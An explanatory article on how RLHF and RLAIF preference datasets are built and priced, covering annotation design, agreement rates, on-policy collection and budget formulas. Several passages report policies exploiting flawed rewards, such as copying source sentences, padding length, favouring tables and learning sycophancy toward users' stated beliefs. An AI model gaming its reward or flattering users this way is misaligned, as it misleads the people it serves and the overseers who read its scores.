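# The cost of preference datasets for RLHF and RLAIF, and what reinforcement-learning fine-tuning can do without them

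## What reinforcement-learning fine-tuning needs before it can start

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in building a language model. The model generates answers to prompts, each answer receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A short program can score answers to an arithmetic problem or a programming task. No such program exists for advice, explanations or poems, so developers have mostly relied on preference datasets, which are large collections of judgments about which of two answers is better. People make those judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and an AI model can make them in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Both kinds of judgment cost money. The dataset is only one part of the training setup, and understanding the other parts helps in judging whether the training can work without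 it.

### From text predictor to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model contains a lot of information but only continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the training that follows, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built by training Llama 3.1 further, gave only the name and the dates in office.

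Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the first part of that conversion. Developers assemble example answers and train the model to imitate them, still by predicting the next token. This teaches the question-and-answer format and some basic skills. But Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, since both depart from the example text. Good examples are also expensive to write. Tone, politeness and creativity rarely come down to one correct answer that a model could copy, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book.

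Reinforcement learning does not use example answers. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with three steps: sample answers from the model, assign each a numerical reward based on its quality, and adjust the model's parameters so that answers with higher rewards become more probable. The loop then repeats with new answers. The reward usually applies to the whole answer, so the algorithm credits or penalizes all its tokens together and needs many samples to identify which habits lead to higher rewards.

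Clay and colleagues write that this loop requires a starting model, a set of prompts, and a reward function, which is any rule that gives an answer a number.

Prompts are the easiest requirement to meet. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues ran the reinforcement-learning stage on about 31,000 prompts that customers had typed into an earlier version of the system. These prompts had no human labels.

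The starting model matters because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model generates. Clay and colleagues tested this with a toy task, producing one particular film quotation, and a reward that paid out only for the complete quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for some 40 training steps and then learned the task, while a smaller model that produced it about 0.5% of the time never learned it. A reward that gives partial credit for near misses can avoid this problem. Pretraining and SFT make decent answers likely enough to be sampled.

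That leaves the reward function, which is where the money goes.

### The objective

In reinforcement-learning terms the model under training is the policy: a rule that gives every possible answer to a prompt a probability. A frozen copy from before this stage, usually the SFT model, serves as the reference model. The standard training objective is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

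E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

- x is a prompt from the training set, and y is an answer that the policy generates to it.
- r(x, y) is the reward, the number that the answer receives.
- E[ … ] is the average over prompts and answers.
- π is the policy, and π_ref is the reference model.
- KL( π ‖ π_ref ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the two agree.
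- β is a constant that the developers choose. A large β holds the policy close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

The second half of the expression is the KL penalty. For a single answer, it is β times the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gives the answer divided by the probability that the reference model gives it. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is about 0.3, which reduces a reward of 1.2 to about 0.9. If training had made the answer 400 times as likely, the penalty would be about 0.6.

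The penalty exists because the reward is usually a flawed stand-in for what people want. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the penalty keeps some variety in the answers and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward is still a valid guide. In the paper's experiments on writing style, the labelers judged only style, so the penalty was also what kept the text coherent and on topic. The case for the penalty is weaker when the reward is harder to exploit. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models, which train on problems with checkable answers, have removed the penalty so that the policy can explore more widely.

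The objective does not specify where r comes from, so a person could type it in, a program could compute it, or another neural network could estimate it. The mathematics and most of the software are the same in each case.

### Why the number is hard to supply

Nobody knows how to write down a reward r that measures whether a reply is helpful. People have tried to write rewards for narrower qualities. Researchers on automatic summarisation long used ROUGE, a score based on the words that a summary shares with one written by a person, and trained models to raise it. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries produced by optimising a reward learned from human judgments to those produced by optimising ROUGE.

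Asking people for the number directly works poorly too. In early experiments Ziegler and colleagues found that labelers struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when they had to give an absolute score. What people can often do is look at two answers and pick one. It is also much less work than writing a good answer from scratch, as Liu and colleagues note. So the usual unit of data is the comparison, or preference pair. An invented one might look like this:

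| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | My landlord wants to raise my rent by 20% next month. What should I do? |
| Answer A | The rules on rent increases depend on where you live. You should consult a lawyer. |
| Answer B | Check your lease first: during a fixed term the landlord often cannot change the rent. Then look up how much written notice your area requires, since one month may be too short. If either rule helps you, reply in writing and ask the landlord to withdraw or delay the increase. A local tenants' group can often check the details for free. |
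| Label | B is better |

Answer A contains no mistake that a program could catch. Answer B is longer, but a formula that rewarded length would also reward padding. The label removes the need for a formula, but it records only that B won, not why or by how much. Real comparisons have the same gap. Liu and colleagues reproduce one from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback, in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. The losing answer is just the name Jacob Zuma. The winning answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, Zuma's successor, and advises checking a recent source. The data don't show whether the labeler rewarded the correct name, the fuller sentence or the caution.

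A preference dataset consists of thousands of such records. Developers typically train a reward model on them and use its output as r. The reward model is a neural network that gives any new answer a score in keeping with the recorded choices.

### RLHF, RLAIF and RLVR

The main methods are named for where the number comes from. The third abbreviation in the table stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

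| Method | What produces the number | What somebody must prepare |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | A reward model fitted to people's comparisons | A preference dataset with human labels |
| RLAIF | A reward model fitted to an AI judge's comparisons, or the judge's own scores | An AI judge with instructions, and often a preference dataset that it labels |
| RLVR | A program that checks the answer | Prompts with known solutions or tests |

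An AI judge is a language model prompted to compare or score answers. Lambert traces the term RLAIF to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, in which a model used a written principle to choose between two answers. The Tülu 3 project named RLVR in late 2024, although rewarding a program for a correct result is about as old as reinforcement learning. If an RLVR prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, the checker extracts the final number from the answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs the answer against a set of tests.

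Developers combine these sources of reward. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model with public weights, used checkable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models fitted to preferences for general requests. A budget for preference data therefore often pays only for the part of training that no checker covers.

### How comparisons came to train language models

The modern form of the idea comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and Atari games to test a way of training systems on goals that a person can recognise but cannot specify or demonstrate. Having a person score everything the system did was impractical, because training took hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, people compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and chose the better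 one. A second network was trained to predict their choices, and its predictions supplied the reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did.

So the reward model began as a way to save on labels. Even then, the team estimated that the labour for one Atari run cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

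Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. About story continuation, they found that 5,000 human choices were enough to teach the model a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred the results to the original model's at least 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summarisation, where a model trained on 60,000 choices learned to copy whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labelers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

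Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation with closer supervision of the labelers and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. Part of the feedback-trained models' advantage came from writing longer summaries, but people still preferred the larger 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

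In 2022, InstructGPT extended the recipe from one task to instructions in general. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The SFT set had roughly 13,000 prompts, and the reward model's set had 33,000. The labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. That comparison somewhat overstates the effect of reinforcement learning, because GPT-3 had no SFT either, but the reinforcement-learning stage also brought a gain over models that did have SFT. OpenAI said that ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same methods with small changes to the data collection, and the three-stage recipe became standard.

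### No preference dataset, or no feedback source

Having no preference data is different from having nothing to train on, though the success of that recipe makes the two easy to confuse. A preference dataset is a stored record of judgments, and a feedback source is anything that can make them, whether people, an AI judge, a test program or the behaviour of users.

A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters might have no preference dataset, but its doctors could compare drafts, an AI judge could score them against written criteria, and a program could check that every prescribed drug appears. Lambert observes that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or a reward model that someone else has published. The published reward model still depends on a preference dataset that another organisation paid for. RLVR is designed to work without a preference dataset.

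Suppose the task is to propose a policy whose effects will show only in fifty years, and no person or machine can tell a better proposal from a worse one. Reinforcement learning then has nothing to learn from, because no reward separates better proposals from worse ones, and a larger budget for labels would not help. This problem is easy to overlook because an AI judge will return a verdict on any pair of answers, and labelers will usually pick one if the form requires it. Training then runs as normal and the reward may well go up, but it measures whatever the judge or the labelers used instead, such as an answer's confident tone or length.

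## Collecting human comparisons, step by step

Most of the work of building a preference dataset comes before and after someone chooses the better of two answers. Developers first need prompts, answers to those prompts, written instructions, and people who can follow them. Afterward, they have to find the bad labels, and they have to collect again once the model has changed. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes this process as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, so outsiders depend on a few projects that published their methods.

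OpenAI collected human comparisons to train InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gathered comparisons from crowdworkers who chatted with its models. *Llama 2* (2023) covers a much larger effort at Meta, with more than 1.4 million comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents 40,476 labeled pairs that Nvidia released for anyone to use.

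| Project | Source of prompts | Answers per prompt | Annotators | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Customers and labelers | 4 to 9 | About 40 screened contractors | Ranking |
| Anthropic's assistant | Crowdworkers, in live chat | 2 at every turn | Crowdworkers, with some 20 supplying about 80% of the early data | Choice, with strength |
| Llama 2 | Annotators | 2 | Vendor staff who passed four tests | Choice, with one of four strengths |
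| HelpSteer3 | Public chatbot logs | 2 | Over 6,400 people, 3 to 5 per pair | Six-point scale |

### Choosing prompts

The prompts determine which subjects the reward model will learn about. OpenAI initially had too few suitable prompts because customers of the original GPT-3 seldom typed plain instructions, so Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to invent tasks. Some included worked examples, and others were modelled on uses customers had described when applying for access. Once an early InstructGPT was available, customers supplied most of the prompts, including 26,584 of the 33,207 in the reward model's training set. OpenAI removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts per user, and filtered out personal details.

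Nvidia drew its prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations, and balanced the sample by language or by topic and difficulty. It told annotators to skip prompts that contained personal data, needed knowledge of events after July 2024, or asked for medical, legal or financial advice. The landlord question in the previous section would probably be skipped as a request for legal advice. Excluding such requests is understandable for a public dataset, but it leaves the reward model with no direct examples of the advice where a bad answer can do the user the most harm.

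Meta had its annotators write the prompts. They began with fairly simple ones and moved on to harder ones as the model improved, which let Meta control the difficulty. But people paid to think of questions may not ask what users ask.

### Generating the answers

If two answers are nearly identical, the choice between them carries little information. Meta sampled each pair from two variants of its model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Anthropic ran several versions of its model at once, partly because reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives.

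Nvidia's pairs came from 17 models by various developers, all licensed for commercial use. To keep ChatGPT's text out of the dataset, the team also replaced the assistant's earlier turns in the logged conversations with turns from these models. The user's next message sometimes didn't fit the new reply before it, but Wang and colleagues checked about a hundred conversations by hand and judged the problem rare.

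Developers can also screen the answers before anyone reads them. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* proposes a filtering step between generation and labeling, so that people spend less time on pairs that would add little.

### Writing the instructions

Without instructions, each annotator must decide alone how to weigh a factual slip against a missing detail. In an example from Nvidia's guidelines, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets both right but names England. Annotators should prefer the first because the user wanted to know the winner. On the guidelines' preference scale, "much better" requires a gap of at least two points between the answers' helpfulness ratings, which run from one to five.

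Few teams get the labeling instructions right the first time. OpenAI amended its instructions throughout the project, and dropped a question about whether an output was "potentially harmful" because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text. Labelers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so they judged the finished model by different priorities from the ones its reward model had learned.

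Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety would make up for the lack of checking. For the harmlessness data, however, it had workers try to provoke bad behaviour and told them to choose the more harmful of two replies, which kept the conversation moving in a harmful direction. The resulting comparisons showed what to avoid but, beyond the first turn, contained no examples of a thoughtful reply to a dangerous request. Bai and colleagues recommend that others ask workers to choose the better reply instead.

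Combining two questions into one also makes labels less consistent. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. When they were asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% and 66.53%. Meta also separated the two, with different guidelines for each, and trained two reward models. With two scores, somebody must later decide how to trade one against the other.

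### Rankings, ratings and ties

Comparisons are the usual training data, but annotators can also rate each answer on its own, say from 1 to 5. Lambert notes that developers often keep such ratings as supplementary information. A developer can later turn them into pairs by matching the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one.

Most relative scales record which answer an annotator prefers and how strongly. Meta's annotators marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Some scales have a midpoint for ties. Others force a choice, so annotators pick almost at random in some near-ties. Allowing ties also has a drawback, because a standard reward model can't learn from a tie which answer to score higher. Nvidia's annotators had no tie option, but averaging their labels produced some zeros, and the team left those pairs out of reward-model training.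 Anthropic discarded every comparison with the weakest available preference and treated the rest as wins and losses, regardless of strength.

OpenAI saved reading time by showing several answers to one prompt. Each of K answers can pair with K − 1 others, and counting that way includes every pair twice, so a full ranking yields

K(K − 1) / 2 pairs.

Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Over InstructGPT's 33,207 prompts, that comes to somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

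These pairs are less useful than the same number of separate comparisons. If a labeler ranks A over B, B over C, and C over D, those three judgments already imply that A beats C, A beats D, and B beats D. A strict ranking of four answers is one of 24 possible orders, so it carries at most about 4.6 bits of information, while six separate two-way choices could carry 6 bits. For nine answers, the limits are about 18.5 bits and 36 bits. Also, if the labeler misses an invented fact in one of nine answers, that mistake can affect all eight pairs that include the answer.

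When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because each answer appeared in as many as K − 1 separate updates. It fitted the particular answers too closely and judged new ones less well. The researchers fixed this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together, which also reduced computation because the reward model had to process each answer only once. Anyone comparing the sizes of two datasets should therefore count prompts as well as pairs.

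Meta preferred two answers per prompt because this let it cover a wider variety of prompts for the same effort.

### Conversations and interfaces

A conversation can yield a label at every turn. In Anthropic's interface, the worker typed a message, saw two replies, chose one and continued the conversation from it, which produced about four comparisons per conversation. Nvidia asked for a label only on the last turn. Labeling every turn gives more data, but the comparisons share a topic and a worker, so their information overlaps, much like that of pairs from a ranking. Labeling every turn also requires a live model that responds quickly. Some of Anthropic's models generated 16 replies and showed the one that a reward model scored highest. This slowed the work enough that workers complained and Anthropic raised their pay.

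Another problem with live chat is that the person who writes the prompt also judges the reply. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with asking whether these should be different people. A judge who did not write the prompt has less reason to reward a reply for agreeing with it. But the conversation then has to wait for the other person's verdict, which makes multi-turn collection impractical.

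Products collect feedback in simpler ways. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers and asked which they prefer, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These buttons rate only one answer at a time, so using the ratings for training requires either a different method or some way of constructing pairs. Small details can also affect the feedback. Lambert notes that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly.

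### Recruiting and testing annotators

Meta gave candidate annotators four tests before they labeled any data. The first was a 50-minute test of grammar, reading and writing. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, and candidates had to match Meta's criteria 80% of the time. The third had 31 questions about answer quality, and candidates had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26 of them. For the last, they wrote at least six sample answers, which Meta's staff graded by hand.

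OpenAI also screened candidates on how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75%, and on how well they recognised and handled sensitive material. Nvidia, working through the vendors Scale AI and Translated, required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the language for tasks in any of 13 languages other than English.

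Anthropic used a much lighter process. It chose the most prolific workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, read their conversations, and kept the ones who wrote well, expecting interesting writers to be good judges too. It also hired workers through the freelance site Upwork, where paying by the hour made it easier to encourage careful work. But the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the data.

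Testing labelers for agreement with researchers selects people who share the researchers' taste, as well as people who read carefully. OpenAI described its models as aligned to the preferences of a specific group, mostly its labelers and researchers. Of the 19 labelers who answered a voluntary survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

### Labeling, checking and discarding

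Recording a preference is often the smallest part of an annotator's work. InstructGPT's labelers scored each output from 1 to 7 and answered a page of yes-or-no questions about it before ranking the outputs. Nvidia's annotators rated each answer on five qualities, wrote 50 to 250 words to justify each helpfulness score, and then explained their preference in another sentence or two. They could use a search engine to check facts, but they could not use a language model.

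Reviewers then look for bad work. Meta had a team of content managers approve, correct or reject annotations. Nvidia relied more on repetition. Three to five people independently rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Nvidia dropped a pair if anyone had marked both answers as invalid. Otherwise it kept the three ratings closest to each other. If those were more than two points apart, it dropped the pair; if not, it averaged them and rounded the result.

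Suppose five people give the labels 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The three closest are 2, 2 and 1, whose average rounds to 2. The published record then indicates that the second answer is better, but not that two of the five people preferred the first. The procedure removes those two labels whether the people misread the prompt or had a different and reasonable view of what makes a good answer.

### What agreement rates measure

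Annotator agreement is the usual measure of label quality, but the published figures come from quite different designs.

| Source | Who agreed with whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Anthropic's researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall question | Crowdworkers with each other | 61.65% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened training labelers with each other | 72.6% |
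| Ouyang and colleagues | Separate labelers, without screening | 77.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Annotators with each other, after filtering | Weighted kappa of 0.89 |

Two people flipping coins would agree half the time, so 63% agreement is closer to chance than it looks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. If chance agreement is 50%, then 63% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26 and 72.6% to about 0.45. HelpSteer3's kappa is much higher, at 0.89, but Nvidia calculated it after removing the outlying labels and the most disputed pairs, and used a version of kappa that penalises small disagreements only lightly. The 0.89 therefore measures how consistent the remaining labels are, not how often two annotators would agree on a new pair.

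InstructGPT's figures also give no sign that screening raised agreement, since labelers who skipped the screening test agreed more often than the screened ones, but this was not a controlled test.

If every pair had a right answer and labelers made mistakes independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeler chose wrongly about 16% of the time. The true error rate should be lower, because some disagreements are not errors.

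Some disagreements between annotators come from errors that more time, a search engine or a specialist would correct. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking. Other disagreements are differences in taste, which checking cannot settle. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. If two annotators disagree about that, a third can break the tie but cannot show that either is wrong. The same person may even answer differently on another day, since preferences shift with time and with how the question is framed.

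Many disputes fall in between, because the prompt leaves out something that matters. InstructGPT's labelers marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous, and they had to guess what the customers had wanted. People can also use the same scale differently. HelpSteer3's English and code labels, which came from Scale AI, cluster around a clear preference for one answer or the other, while the multilingual labels from Translated cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so the answers differed less in quality.

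OpenAI tested whether preferences differed between groups of labelers. Reward models trained on the choices of four-fifths of the labelers predicted those labelers' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time, so one group's average preferences carried over fairly well to another. The test was limited because all the labelers had passed the same screening. It also couldn't measure differences between individuals, because the reward models had no information about who had made each choice.

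### Length, style and flattery

Careless errors tend to cancel out over thousands of labels, but a bias that annotators share remains. It can even raise agreement, because five annotators who all favour longer answers are more likely to choose the same one.

Lambert lists several such biases. Annotators may favour verbose answers, certain formatting, or good openings. They may also reward sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement with the user's stated beliefs even at the expense of the truth. He considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct in training. Sycophancy is harder to deal with because it reflects a human tendency that few developers would think to cover in their instructions.

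Style can decide a comparison when the content is equally good. When Meta compared its finished chat model with ChatGPT on factual questions, annotators sometimes chose Meta's model for its style although both had answered correctly. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to reward that style.

Annotation instructions can reduce one bias while introducing another. Nvidia told annotators to prefer the shorter answer when two were otherwise tied. In the same guidelines, it told them that readable formatting, such as lists and tables, should generally count in an answer's favour. This is sensible for a single comparison, but a policy trained with reinforcement learning on thousands of such labels may start adding unnecessary tables.

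Bias from an answer's position on the screen is simpler to check. HelpSteer3's average label was −0.003 on its scale from −3 to 3, so annotators showed almost no overall preference for the first or second answer.

### Delivery under a vendor contract

Most teams buy comparisons from a specialist company. According to Lambert, good vendors have more demand than they can staff, so they favour customers with large budgets or well-known names, and newcomers may have to wait. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard terms often prohibit buyers from publishing what they make with the data, which may be one reason so few human preference datasets are public.

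In Lambert's account, a small contract costs around $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. The buyer uses the early batches largely to find misunderstandings in the labels and revise the instructions, and should expect to discard a larger share of these batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

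The schedule is hard to change. Vendors assign workers weeks or months ahead, particularly for mathematics and code, so a buyer whose model isn't ready often can't postpone. A team without a working training pipeline can't tell whether the first batches were good, so it can't give the vendor useful feedback. Collection continues through the final weeks anyway, with annotators comparing answers from a model the team no longer trusts. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never contributes to a finished model.

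### Retraining, and why comparisons go stale

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's answers, so the reward model soon scores answers that may be better, longer or stranger than any in the comparisons it was trained on. Its scores become less reliable while the policy is learning to raise them.

Developers therefore want on-policy data, meaning comparisons between answers from the model in training or a closely related one. Meta's work on *Llama 2* is the best-documented example. Its annotators delivered comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of the model, using the latest versions to generate answers for new comparisons. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last, as Meta added annotators and they worked faster. More than half of all the comparisons arrived in the last four weeks.

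The later comparisons were also harder to make. As both answers improved, annotators chose "negligibly better" or "unsure" much more often, and "significantly better" less often. Anthropic noticed a similar trend. Its reward model predicted workers' choices 74% of the time for answers from its earliest models, but only 67% of the time for those from its newest. Each round takes at least as much effort per label as the one before.

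To test whether fresh data was worth collecting, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained two policies with identical settings, one using about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest model and the other using the same number split evenly between early, intermediate and recent data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Dataset size cannot explain the result, but the experiment does not fully isolate freshness, because the newer data also contained better and more varied answers.

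Old comparisons remain somewhat useful. Meta mixed public datasets of other models' answers into its own data and saw no harm to its reward models. Most of the answers compared for InstructGPT came from models trained only with SFT, and the rest came from later policies, but the method still worked. Lambert supports on-policy collection but concedes that the need for it is not well documented.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its next generation of models in six rounds, collecting new annotations in each round and using harder prompts as the model improved. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected up to that point, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

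## What a human preference dataset costs

Developers have to pay annotators for each round of collection, and few publish what they paid. Prices reported in papers range from about $0.10 to $1.30 per comparison, but they are for quite different kinds of work. A comparison that needs a lawyer or a physicist can cost more than fifty times as much. A short formula accounts for most of the variation in price.

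### A formula for the budget

The cost of a dataset is roughly

cost = F + N · m · t · w / [(1 − d)(1 − g)]

- F is the fixed cost, which does not depend on the number of pairs. It covers writing the instructions, setting up the interface, testing annotators and paying the staff who run the project.
- N is the number of usable pairs that the developer wants at the end.
- m is the average number of labels per pair. A value of 1.2 could mean that one person labels every pair and a second person checks a fifth of them.
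- t is the average time for one label, in hours, including reading, fact-checking and any written explanation.
- w is the hourly wage that the annotator receives.
- d is the share of labeled pairs that the developer throws away.
- g is the vendor's gross margin, the share of the customer's payment that remains after the vendor has paid the annotators.

The numerator is the wage bill if no pairs are discarded. Dividing by 1 − d adds the wages for discarded pairs. At a discard rate of 20%, a developer must pay for 100 pairs to get 80 good ones. Dividing by 1 − g converts wages into the price the customer pays. If the vendor keeps 33% of that price, $67 of wages costs the customer $100, which is a markup of about 49% on wages rather than 33%. A team that hires annotators directly can set g to zero, but it must then do the vendor's recruiting and management itself, which raises F.

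The formula counts the same labeling cost for a discarded pair as for a kept one. That is right for pairs that fail a check after labeling, but a pair that a filter removes before anyone reads it has no labor cost. The terms also affect one another. Hiring annotators at $15 an hour instead of $25 saves nothing if their carelessness raises the discard rate from 20% to 52%. Collecting more labels per pair can also raise the discard rate, because a third opinion often reveals a disagreement.

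### Two worked budgets

The figures in this table are illustrative, not quoted by a vendor. Both budgets leave out F and assume 50,000 usable pairs, 1.2 labels per pair, a discard rate of 20% and a vendor margin of 33%.

| | General labeling | Expert labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Time per label | 3 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Hourly wage | $25 | $100 |
| Labels to pay for | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Hours of work | 3,750 | 25,000 |
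| Wages | $93,750 | $2.5 million |
| Price including the vendor's margin | about $140,000 | about $3.7 million |
| Price per usable pair | about $2.80 | about $75 |

To end up with 50,000 pairs, the developer needs annotators to label 62,500, which takes 75,000 labels at 1.2 per pair. At three minutes each, the labels take 3,750 hours and cost $93,750 in wages. Dividing that by 0.67 gives about $140,000. Under the expert budget, the same number of labels takes 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person.

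A small vendor contract of the kind Lambert describes, at around $500,000, would buy about 179,000 usable pairs under the general assumptions or about 6,700 under the expert ones.

Leaving out the fixed costs, F, matters more for the cheaper dataset. If F were $100,000, it would add $2 to each of the 50,000 pairs, raising the general budget by about 70% but the expert budget by less than 3%. With only 5,000 pairs, it would add $20 to each, and most of a general-labeling budget would be spent on preparation.

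### Which terms matter most

Starting from the general budget and changing one term at a time gives the following prices, again without F.

| Change | New price |
|---|---|
| None | $140,000 |
| Time per label from 3 to 20 minutes | $933,000 |
| Wage from $25 to $100 an hour | $560,000 |
| Labels per pair from 1.2 to 3 | $350,000 |
| Usable pairs from 50,000 to 100,000 | $280,000 |
| Discard rate from 20% to 40% | $187,000 |
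| Vendor margin from 33% to 46% | $174,000 |

Doubling N, m, t or w doubles the price, but in practice they vary by different amounts. The comparisons that taught Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot to do backflips took under four seconds each, while checking a legal argument or a proof can easily take twenty minutes. Wages for labeling vary more than tenfold. The discard rate, however, would have to rise from 20% to 60% to double the price.

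The questions that take longest to judge usually need a specialist, so time and wages tend to rise together. This makes the expert budget almost 27 times the general one, although each label takes less than seven times as long and the wage is four times as high.

Developers choose how many pairs to collect, and the large laboratories have collected many. At $2.80 each, the 1.4 million comparisons behind *Llama 2* would cost about $4 million. At the specialist price of $75 each, they would cost more than $100 million, which helps explain why nobody uses specialists for every comparison.

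### Published prices per pair

Only a few papers give a price for a human comparison. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates $0.10 to $0.70 for each pair that people checked for the AI company Skywork. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) uses $0.67. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives ¥6.3, or roughly $0.90. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses about $1.30.

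| Source | What the price is for | Price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Checking existing pairs, with AI help | $0.10–$0.70 | A small team, including unpaid authors |
| Lee and colleagues | Classifying 304 words of text | $0.67 | A vendor's list price |
| *HRLAIF* | A pair labeled by three people | about $0.90 | Three labels |
| Banerjee and colleagues | A red-teaming dialogue | about $1.30 | Crowdworkers' pay only |

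All of these are well below the $2.80 in the general budget, and much of the gap is overhead. A three-minute label at $25 an hour costs $1.25 in wages, and second opinions, discarded pairs and the vendor's margin multiply that by 2.2. Quoted prices per comparison can therefore differ by more than a factor of two for the same annotator pay, depending on how much overhead they include.

The Skywork price is also low for other reasons. Its annotators worked on pairs that other groups had already published, so they did not have to write prompts or wait for a model to answer. They could consult search engines and language models, and an AI model had often checked the objective questions before they started. The team prioritized pairs with a fairly clear answer and discarded those that an annotator couldn't decide. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes.

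Even so, $0.70 for five minutes would be a wage of only $8.40 an hour. The figure may be low partly because some of the paper's authors labeled pairs without pay. A company that copied the method would have to pay for that time. Together, fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in all.

Liu and colleagues at Skywork use a planning figure of $0.50 per human-checked pair, at which $50,000 buys 100,000 pairs. Under the general assumptions above, the same money buys about 18,000. Which estimate suits a buyer depends on which of the two situations is closer to their own.

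Lee and colleagues estimated the $0.67 figure from a list price rather than from actual spending. They multiplied Google Cloud's 2023 rate for human classification, about $0.11 per 50 words, by the 304 words in an example. The list price should already include the vendor's margin, but the estimate leaves out annotator training, specialist labor and project setup. Because the rate is based on length, a long, obvious comparison also costs more than a short, difficult one.

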